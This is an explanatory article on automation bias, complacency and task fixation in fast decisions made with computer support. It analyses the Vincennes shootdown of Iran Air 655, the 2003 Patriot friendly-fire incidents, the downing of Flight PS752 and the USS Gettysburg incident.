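# Automation bias and task fixation in fast human decisions made with computer support

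## What the operator and the computer each do, and how the pair goes wrong

A decision support system uses a computer to collect, sort or interpret data, or to recommend an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Air-defence crews, airline pilots and power-station operators use these systems, often with only seconds or minutes to decide. The systems usually help, but they also make some new errors possible, which psychologists, engineers and accident investigators have studied for several decades.

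An operator in the air-defence room of a warship is a typical user. A symbol appears on her screen with a course, a speed, an altitude and the label "unknown". The computer has already joined a string of radar echoes, which she never sees, into one moving object, called a track. It has also attached the aircraft's reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers in code. The replies come in numbered modes, some military and some shared with civil aircraft. If the aircraft is flying at 360 miles an hour and she first notices it at 30 miles, she has five minutes before it is overhead. In that time she also has to listen to two radio circuits, follow the ship's own helicopter and tell her captain what she thinks the aircraft is.

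### Four stages of help

A computer can do varying amounts of this work for her. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the help into four stages: gathering data, interpreting them, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. They argued that automation changes the person's work rather than simply removing some of it. The two main American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, illustrate this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list the functions of both.

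In the first stage, the radar detects and tracks objects, and Aegis can automatically send IFF queries to everything inside a chosen area. The operator still has to know what the sensors cannot detect and notice when a reply might belong to another aircraft.

The next step is to interpret the track. In manual mode, the operator uses its position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions to decide whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile. In automatic mode, the system assigns the label by applying rules to much the same data, and the operator is left to check whether the label fits the evidence. Aegis can also delete tracks that fit a preset description of clutter, such as weather echoes. Deletions are harder to check because nothing on the screen prompts the operator to do so.

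At the third stage, both systems can pick out the threatening tracks and leave the operator to fire. She has to account for anything the rules don't cover, such as an airliner due out of the nearby airport at about that time. At the fourth stage, both can fire without her at any target that meets set criteria, and she can only call a halt. How effectively she can do so depends on how much time and information she has.

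Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that models like this four-stage scheme may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where predictions often fail to match observations. A person under pressure may well act on a label first and look at the data afterwards, if at all. It is safer to use the four stages as a list of points where someone could have checked than as a description of how people think.

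### The names of the errors

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of studies, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. For half of the students, the screen also showed messages from an automated aid, which announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

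An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, a gauge enters its red zone, no message appears, and the student does not respond. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong automated report or recommendation although other available data contradict it, as when a message calls for a reset and the student performs it even though the gauges show no need for one. Both errors stem from *automation bias*, which is using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing the other available evidence. A student who reads the messages and ignores the gauges shows this bias even during long stretches when every message is correct.

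*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Reliability* here means the share of cases in which the system is right. For example, a plant operator is complacent if he checks a pump controller once an hour when it fails every week and a failure floods the room in ten minutes. He may do this for some time without harm, because complacency is a habit of checking and leads to an error only when the controller fails between checks. Nobody can call him complacent without first saying how often he should have checked, which for many real systems is a matter of opinion.

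Researchers disagree about where automation bias ends and complacency begins. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Skitka counts both omission and commission errors as products of automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely used review of the experiments, does the same, and treats bias and complacency as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. The wider usage is useful to investigators, who can record that someone missed an unreported fault without first deciding what state of mind caused it.

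How far an operator should trust an aid depends on both its reliability and the *base rate*, which is how common a condition is before anyone considers the evidence about the particular case. Suppose an aid sorts aircraft into hostile and harmless, classifies 94% of each kind correctly, and works in a region where one aircraft in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 aircraft, it correctly flags 94 of the 100 hostile ones, but it also flags 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about one "hostile" label in seven is correct.

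The remaining terms describe errors that people also make without a computer. *Task fixation* means staying on one task, display or goal for too long and neglecting others that need attention, as when a pilot works on a faulty warning light while the fuel runs low. Experimental psychologists who measure this in the laboratory call it *attentional tunnelling*. For example, a volunteer might follow a guidance symbol so closely that they respond late, or never, to a light that comes on beside it.

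In *scenario fulfilment*, a person unconsciously distorts incoming data to fit a preconceived account of events. For example, an operator who expects an attack reads rising altitudes as a descent. In a *plan continuation error*, a person may read new evidence correctly but still continue with a plan that the evidence counts against, as when a flight crew continues its landing after a storm has reached the runway. The two errors can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a crew that misread the storm would fly the same path as one that saw it and continued anyway.

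### Right or wrong, followed or not

All of these errors fit into a table with two questions. Was the computer right? Did the person go along with it?

| | The person follows the computer | The person departs from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| The computer is right | Sound reliance; no error | Overriding or passing over a right machine: scenario fulfilment, when someone bends correct data to fit a story; task fixation and plan continuation, when a correct warning goes unheeded |
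| The computer is wrong | Trusting a wrong machine: commission error after a false report, omission error after a false silence; automation bias and complacency lead here | Sound override; no error |

Here, a monitoring aid's silence counts as a report that all is well, so the omission error appears beside the commission error. Fixation, scenario fulfilment and plan continuation are listed in their usual cells but can occur in others. For example, a person absorbed in one display can fail to notice that an aid has missed a fault on another, and a false label from a computer can lead someone to form a mistaken explanation and then interpret later data to fit it. Parasuraman and Riley's terms for the two bad cells are misuse, for over-reliance on automation, and disuse, for neglect of automation that would have helped.

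Kahn and colleagues give a fatal example of each kind of failure. In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system misclassified two aircraft of the American-led coalition as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person trusted its wrong identification and confirmed the engagement. In 1988, the crew of USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down a climbing airliner that they had reported as a descending military aircraft.

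In the second case, the computer was right at the first of the four stages, and the crew went wrong at the second, which they carried out largely themselves. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the sensor data were accurate, but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgement. Kahn and colleagues come close to treating the case as a plain override when they write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the chairman's account is the better guide to what the equipment could do. Whether a computer was right often depends on which stage is meant.

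A verdict such as "the operator erred while using a computer" covers both misuse, in which the operator follows a computer that is wrong, and disuse, in which the operator rejects one that is right. These errors call for nearly opposite remedies. To reduce misuse, a navy or an airline can keep the raw data in view, teach its crews how the system fails and make them find a second source before they act. To reduce disuse, it needs crews to give the computer's data more weight and to have a reason before they set a correct reading aside. General advice to trust the computer less should reduce misuse but increase disuse.

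Organisations differ in how much they rely on automation. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode and trained its crews by rote drill, while the Navy preferred human decisions and warned sailors that their equipment might malfunction. Both services had disasters. The contrast is somewhat oversimplified, because the Navy training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so it cannot show what the ship's crew had learned.

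In Skitka's study, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to about 83 of those 88, and students without it to about 72. On the other twelve events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six silent events on average, against 0.2 for those without it, and committed 3.9 commission errors by obeying wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Switching off the aid would have removed every commission error but increased their total mistakes. The true margin may be wider, because the published averages add up only if students without the aid received full marks on the six events where the aid gave a wrong instruction, and they did much worse than that on ordinary events.

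### What each kind of evidence measures

Accident inquiries, experiments and questionnaires provide different evidence about these errors. An inquiry uses recordings and testimony to reconstruct in detail what the screen showed and what the crew reported in real danger. It cannot establish how often such errors occur, because a crew that catches the same false reading in time seldom gets an inquiry. Experiments can measure error rates, because the experimenter knows when the aid is wrong and can run a second group without it. The second group matters for omission errors because people also miss things unaided. Experimental tasks are simplified and the volunteers risk nothing, although the 2010 review found automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices. Questionnaires measure what people believe about a system. Skitka's students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%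 when it was 94%, yet most of them still obeyed wrong instructions, so low stated trust is poor evidence that people are checking.

Researchers who observe systems in service count errors in ordinary work, such as routine flights, or collect incident reports from crews. They often cannot establish afterwards whether the computer was right, and crews do not report everything. Theories predict when errors should become more common, and experiments can test those predictions. Trials of countermeasures compare error rates with and without a new display, a training course or a rule. These trials have to count both how often people follow the computer when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. If a trial counts only the first kind of error, a course that teaches people to ignore the computer altogether will look completely successful.

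## The naval inquiry into USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's range, altitude and IFF replies from take-off until the missiles hit, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with the ship's data second by second, which is seldom possible. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense published his report that August, with endorsements by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

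Fogarty had no flight recorder or wreckage from Iran, and his analysts could not recover what the captain and his two closest officers had called up on their own consoles. Nobody had recorded the ship's internal voice circuits, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis that draws on interviews with the captain. The tapes therefore establish what data the computer held, but the account of who said what, and when, rests mostly on memory. Fogarty was also Crist's director of policy and plans, so the command that ran the Gulf operation was investigating itself.

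### USS Stark and the summer of 1988

American warships were in the Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter approached one of them, the frigate USS *Stark*. Dotterway recounts the encounter from the Navy's investigation. The frigate's radar detected the fighter at 70 nautical miles (the unit used here for all distances at sea, about 15% longer than a land mile). At 43 miles an operator noticed that the fighter's fire-control radar had locked on to the ship, and he asked to send a standard warning. The officer in charge told him to wait, because the aircraft might change course. At 22.5 miles the fighter fired a missile, which the crew first mistook for a surface contact. By the time they broadcast a warning, the fighter was 12 miles away and had fired twice, in an attack that killed 37 sailors.

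The *Stark*'s crew had given the benefit of the doubt to an aircraft that was attacking them. Afterwards, American captains in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. In Crowe's words, they "do not have to be shot at before responding". The *Vincennes* entered the Gulf a year later, and Fogarty listed the *Stark* incident among sixteen reasons for her captain's decision to fire.

The Vincennes's crew had more recent reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

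### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. The *Vincennes*'s helicopter went to watch them, and its crew reported that the boats had fired on it. Captain Will Rogers took his ship and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* towards the boats and obtained permission to engage. Both ships opened fire at 10:13 local time.

Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The pilot climbed normally along a 20-mile-wide airway. The *Vincennes*, manoeuvring against the boats, ended up about a mile from its centreline, so the airliner flew almost straight towards her. The distances and altitudes below come from the ship's computer.

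| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | In the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor looks through the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | A radio operator sends the first warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
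| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells the task-force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles and Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The tactical information coordinator starts calling out the aircraft's range at every gap on the internal circuit |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers orders the launch; the missiles hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

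Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Fogarty gave seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to the missile strike. The two figures cannot both be right, because the missiles needed more than three seconds to fly, but the whole encounter took roughly seven minutes. Rogers first heard of a possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. At 10:20 one of the ship's two guns jammed. An officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

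Radio operators warned the aircraft repeatedly, and the Vincennes crew took the lack of an answer as another sign of hostile intent. Fogarty thought the pilot probably was not listening to the civil distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control stations. He also found the warnings too vague for a pilot to know which aircraft the operators were addressing.

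### A reply from another aircraft

The identification supervisor had a separate set for sending IFF queries by hand. It displayed only replies from within a chosen band of distance, called the range gate. When the airliner took off, he selected its track on his console, and the gate lay over the airfield. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew about six miles. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Any military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas could answer his query, and its reply would appear on his set while he had the airliner selected.

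Such a reply would not normally have reached the ship, because the curve of the earth blocks signals from the ground at that distance. But that morning, a layer of air up to about 485 feet above the sea was bending radio waves along the surface. The supervisor read a reply with the code 1100 in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code, and he announced an F-14 on the internal circuit.

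This reconstruction is partly inference, since nobody identified the aircraft that replied. But the tapes show that the airliner sent only Mode III, the mode shared by civil and military aircraft, and that its code never changed. The crew of USS *Sides*, a frigate 18 miles away, also saw a Mode III reply.

The crew of the *Vincennes* had two ways to catch the mistake. The main computer ran its own IFF queries and attached each reply to a track, and it had recorded no Mode II reply for this one. The tactical information coordinator also queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only Mode III. The crew kept the F-14 label despite both results. This was partly excusable because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along the civil airways, so a civil reply did not prove that an aircraft was civilian, though a military reply could still count against it. The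 airline schedule did not correct the mistake either, because the supervisor, according to Dotterway, ruled out Flight 655 for being 27 minutes late.

### The reported descent

As the airliner came closer, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, took "every open shot" he could get on the internal circuit to report on it. He told investigators that he feared the senior officers would get sidetracked by the gunboats and forget the aircraft. By the end he was shouting. According to Crist, he reported that the aircraft was gaining speed and losing altitude at 1,000 feet per mile. It was climbing the whole time, and he could have seen this from the numbers on his own console.

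Most of the senior officers' information came from four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, and operators could attach a short label to an aircraft. After the supervisor's announcement, someone labelled this track "F-14", so the wrong identity was visible to everyone. The screens could not display altitude in real time. Officers had to read it from a small numerical display on a console, where the correct altitude was easy to miss among the aircraft's course, speed, range and other figures.

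Because the witnesses' memories differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that "Stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Once convinced that he was tracking an F-14, the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", though the medical officers told him only that the concept could apply.

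Fogarty mentioned task fixation only in that sentence and never said who had it. The most likely candidate is Rogers, who kept his screen and console focused on the gunboats. If so, the coordinator gave a false report while trying to break his captain's fixation.

It is hard to know how many people perceived a descent before the missiles were launched. Several remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, while it was falling into the sea. At least some of the ship's crew probably remembered this descent as happening earlier than it did. Some also recalled hearing "F-14" in the first minute, well before the supervisor reported a military reply. The F-14 identification may have come before the evidence for it, or they may have misremembered the timing here too.

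The crew's version reached Washington almost unaltered. The ship reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. In his first public account, Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its air corridor, with electronic signs of an F-14. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, later compared that account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted it on every point.

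### How much the errors mattered

The three officers agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending might have affected his decision. Fogarty wrote that the coordinator's reports "could have influenced" it. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, who had passed the reports to Rogers without checking them.

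Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake, but he doubted that it was decisive. An aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight at a ship in combat and ignoring her warnings. He argued that it could have attacked in the last nine miles even at its true altitude. Without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe recommended cancelling the letter of censure, and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Carlucci as saying that even the combined errors did not "change the picture in a decisive way".

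Fogarty's opinion of the computer is hard to reconcile with this. He wrote that if Rogers had used it "as the sole source of his tactical information", Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft. The computer's data included neither the military reply nor the descent, but did include everything else on Crowe's list that a sensor could measure, such as the straight course and the shrinking range. So if Fogarty was right, those facts might not have led Rogers to fire without the two errors.

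The order of events partly supports Crist. At 10:21 the ship's crew had announced that they would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, apparently because of the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings. Rogers then let the aircraft pass that point because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. The label had not been enough to make him fire, and the descent reports were among the last things he heard before firing.

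The reports of a descent may have come too late to matter, though. Crowe put the first one 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The coordinator testified that he first reported a descent when the airliner was at 11 miles. The computer showed it at 12 miles at 10:24:00, and Rogers gave the order five seconds later, so by the coordinator's account he spoke at about the moment of the order or just after it. Other witnesses remembered talk of a descent when the airliner was as far out as 25 miles. Rogers did name the reported descent among his reasons, but he also named more than a dozen others, and the aircraft would soon be too close for his missiles to be useful. It seems safer to say that the F-14 label shaped the whole encounter than that the descent report decided it.

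The captain of USS *Sides* was watching the same aircraft and judged it harmless, although the *Vincennes* had told his crew that it was an F-14. It would pass clear of his ship and was sending no radar signals. He also considered what an F-14 could do against a ship and how earlier flights had behaved. Some of his crew thought it was a civilian flight and said so loudly. The comparison is rough because, unlike the *Vincennes*, the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not coming towards her. Her captain's judgement shows only that an officer could hear "F-14" and still decide not to treat the aircraft as a threat.

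### Other explanations of the false descent

Scenario fulfilment is an after-the-fact diagnosis of one man's state of mind. Fogarty also offered a simpler possible explanation in the report. The coordinator may have read out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his display.

The coordinator's recollection fits a misreading of range as altitude fairly well. He correctly remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away. He then remembered no change until 11 miles, followed by a report at every mile, and he placed the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles when the missiles were launched. Someone who read the range as thousands of feet would see 11, 10 and 9, a loss of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate Crist gives.

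A slip of this kind does not rule out scenario fulfilment. An operator with no theory about the aircraft might have noticed that he had reported 11,000 feet at two different distances, or looked again when the figure began to fall. If he was expecting an attack, a falling number would have seemed right and given him no reason to check. One case cannot show how much the slip and the expectation each contributed to the error.

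Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves during a battle. Fogarty and Crowe both saw this weakness. Fogarty wanted altitude shown on the large screens, and Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending".

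Yet people in the room were reading the altitude correctly. In radio warnings to the airliner, the ship's operators gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21, and then 9,000 and 10,000 at 10:22. One officer also saw that the aircraft was rising slowly. He jumped up and told Rogers that it was a possible commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Poor display design helps explain why nobody corrected the coordinator, but not why he reported a descent in the first place. It better explains the IFF error, where the gate's failure to follow the selected track led directly to the supervisor's mistake. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

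The evidence for deference to colleagues is stronger, because those involved admitted it. The air-warfare adviser had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers relied on the adviser and did not usually read his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs.

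A change in the crew's seating and duties made this worse. Rogers had placed his best air-warfare officer beside him as adviser, but that officer also had to handle the radio link to the task-force commander. A less experienced officer took over the post normally responsible for coordinating the ship's air defence, and Fogarty found that he acted largely as a console operator. The adviser thought him weak and took the lead himself, so a petty officer's reports reached the captain through one busy man who did not check them. Crowe, though sympathetic to the crew, agreed that someone should have confirmed a report of descent that came so close to the moment of firing.

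Other critics blame the captain. Commander David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, wrote in a naval journal in 1989 that the crew of the *Vincennes* had been eager to show what their ship could do. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. These points count against the inquiry's lenient verdict on Rogers, because he might have avoided the gunfight that took up most of his attention. They help explain why he had so little time to check his crew's reports, but not why the crew reported that a climbing aircraft was descending.

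### The reused track number

Rogers later gave his own account, which Dotterway sets out. American ships shared their radar tracks over a data link and gave each track a four-digit number. The *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* numbered it 4131. The ships' systems then kept 4131 for the airliner, and 4474 was reassigned to a different aircraft. Rogers said that at 10:22, unaware of the change, he asked for the status of 4474, and that an operator told him it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

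Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. During that minute, someone at a console called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, a speed it never reached. Confusing it with the second aircraft would explain the figure. Dotterway compared the witnesses' recollections with the system data and agreed with Rogers. She concluded that the failure to tell the two aircraft apart had mattered more than stress.

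Fogarty had found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the encounter, and he ruled out a confusion of tracks over the data link. This does not fully rebut Rogers's claim, which concerns the number 4474. There are stronger objections to it. The log has one altitude for the distant aircraft and no sign of a descent. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, before the coordinator gave his last reports. He tied those reports to ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which cannot have come from an aircraft 110 miles away. The account of the question and answer at 10:22 also depends on the memory of Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the matter. The reused number may explain one early report of a descent and the wrong speed, but it cannot explain the last reports.

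### Which kind of error it was

Aegis did not recommend that Rogers fire. It had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew disregarded that for what a colleague was shouting. The error therefore belongs in the table of right and wrong computers under cases where a person departs from a computer that is right. Writers often cite the *Vincennes* as a case of automation bias instead. Cummings, for example, pairs it with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a case in which automated recommendations can confuse or mislead operators. She also describes the airliner as climbing away from the ship, when it was climbing towards the ship.

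The IFF error is harder to classify. The identification supervisor's reliance on one reply on a screen looks like automation bias, and the design of the gate misled him. But the reply was probably genuine, and he attached it to the wrong aircraft. The crew then kept his label although the computer's entry for the track contradicted it. Here too, people passed over correct data, because they trusted each other too readily. Fogarty asked for more research on stress in ships like this one, and the Navy later funded a programme of it.

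The officer in charge on the *Stark* made the opposite mistake about the threat, but his error belongs in the same category. His equipment had correctly detected a fire-control radar locked on to his ship, and he decided to wait.

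## Other air-defence shootdowns

In 2003, two Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft that their computers had wrongly classified as missiles. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made the opposite error fifteen years earlier, when they passed over correct data. Patriot is a land-based system of radars, computers and launchers. During the invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles rather than provide general air defence, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

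### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed him and his navigator. An RAF Board of Inquiry examined the wreckage, the data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

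The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. Following their rules of engagement, they sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

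The IFF query was only partly an independent check. A reply would have cleared the Tornado, but the lack of one added little because the computer had already treated it as evidence of a missile.

The RAF Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF set had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Groundcrew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the set answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though if the whole set had lost power, it would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

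The Patriot crew had almost no other information to check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF set was not working.

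The crew could also have waited, and the Board thought the computer would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats and neglected the specific weapons Iraq had and how to spot a false alarm.

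The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado clearly trusted a machine that was wrong, but the case is a rather weak example of automation bias. A commission error requires other available data that contradict the machine, and the crew had hardly any. The people who set the criteria and planned the aircraft's route had far more time to prevent the accident. The Board noted that the planners might have chosen another route if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

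### One mistake in 20,000 flights

The second aircraft was an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Its pilot, Nathan White, died instantly (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, but its full report is classified and its public summary does not describe the crew's decision. The summary does record that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile.

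Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The pilot thought the battery was the enemy's and bombed its radar.

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, a rate low enough that peacetime trials could easily have missed it. On these figures, though, two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly, nearly one in five. This is a base-rate effect, because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

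The "anti-radiation missile" label was probably even less trustworthy. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and the Board's summary mentions no attack by an anti-radiation missile. A crew who knew this could reasonably have doubted the label, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw the label early in the war, before anyone could have compiled these figures.

The Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft could not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board wanted operators to have more control, supported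 by new software, displays and training.

That recommendation could make missile defence less effective. Patriot crews engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. If they had hesitated, some might have got through. Without a data link or another source of evidence, more control would also have given the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado little more than extra time to look at the same symbol.

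### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. The launcher was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Janes (2020). An operator, rather than software, decided that the aircraft was a threat, but his display showed it in the wrong place.

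*PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020) traces the error to the launcher crew's failure to align the launcher correctly with north after it moved to a new position. Every bearing on the display was then 107 degrees too high. The airliner was south-east of the launcher and flying north-west, but to the operator it appeared to be in the south-west and flying north-east, as if it were approaching Tehran from outside.

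The operator detected the aircraft at 02:43:56 UTC. Twenty-five seconds later he tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds after that. The decision took 45 seconds, give or take a few because the records are imprecise. He fired a second missile half a minute after the first.

Most of the evidence that the aircraft was harmless was outside the launcher. The airliner was at a normal height on its planned route, and its transponder was working. Two hours before take-off, the military had also begun requiring airliners to get clearance from the air-defence network before starting their engines. The coordination centre the operator was trying to reach had cleared Flight 752 about 20 minutes earlier.

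The operator also had a safeguard that did not depend on his display. If he could not reach the coordination centre and received no order to fire, the rules forbade him to fire. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, an unanswered query was grounds for firing. The operator fired without an order, and the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran lists this breach as the last link in the chain but does not explain it.

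A Canadian government team put more of the blame on his commanders in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, published in June 2021, arguing that they should have noticed so large a misalignment. Under the procedures Iran described, the commanders had very likely already discussed other departures from the same airport with the operator. If so, those aircraft would also have appeared in the wrong direction, and comparing one with its known route would have exposed the fault. The unit would then have had much longer than 45 seconds to catch the error. The team inferred these conversations from the procedures and did not have recordings of them.

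The timings also come from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. The Prime Minister of Canada said the team had found Iran's official account "disingenuous, misleading, and superficial". The misalignment plausibly explains why the aircraft looked threatening, but the evidence about what the operator and his commanders knew is much weaker than the computer record from the *Vincennes*.

### USS Gettysburg

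Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected just before a missile hit it, and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship like the *Vincennes*, was defending the carrier against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had launched drones and cruise missiles that night.

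U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The Navy released the underlying investigation with many passages blacked out. Journalists who read it also describe equipment problems.

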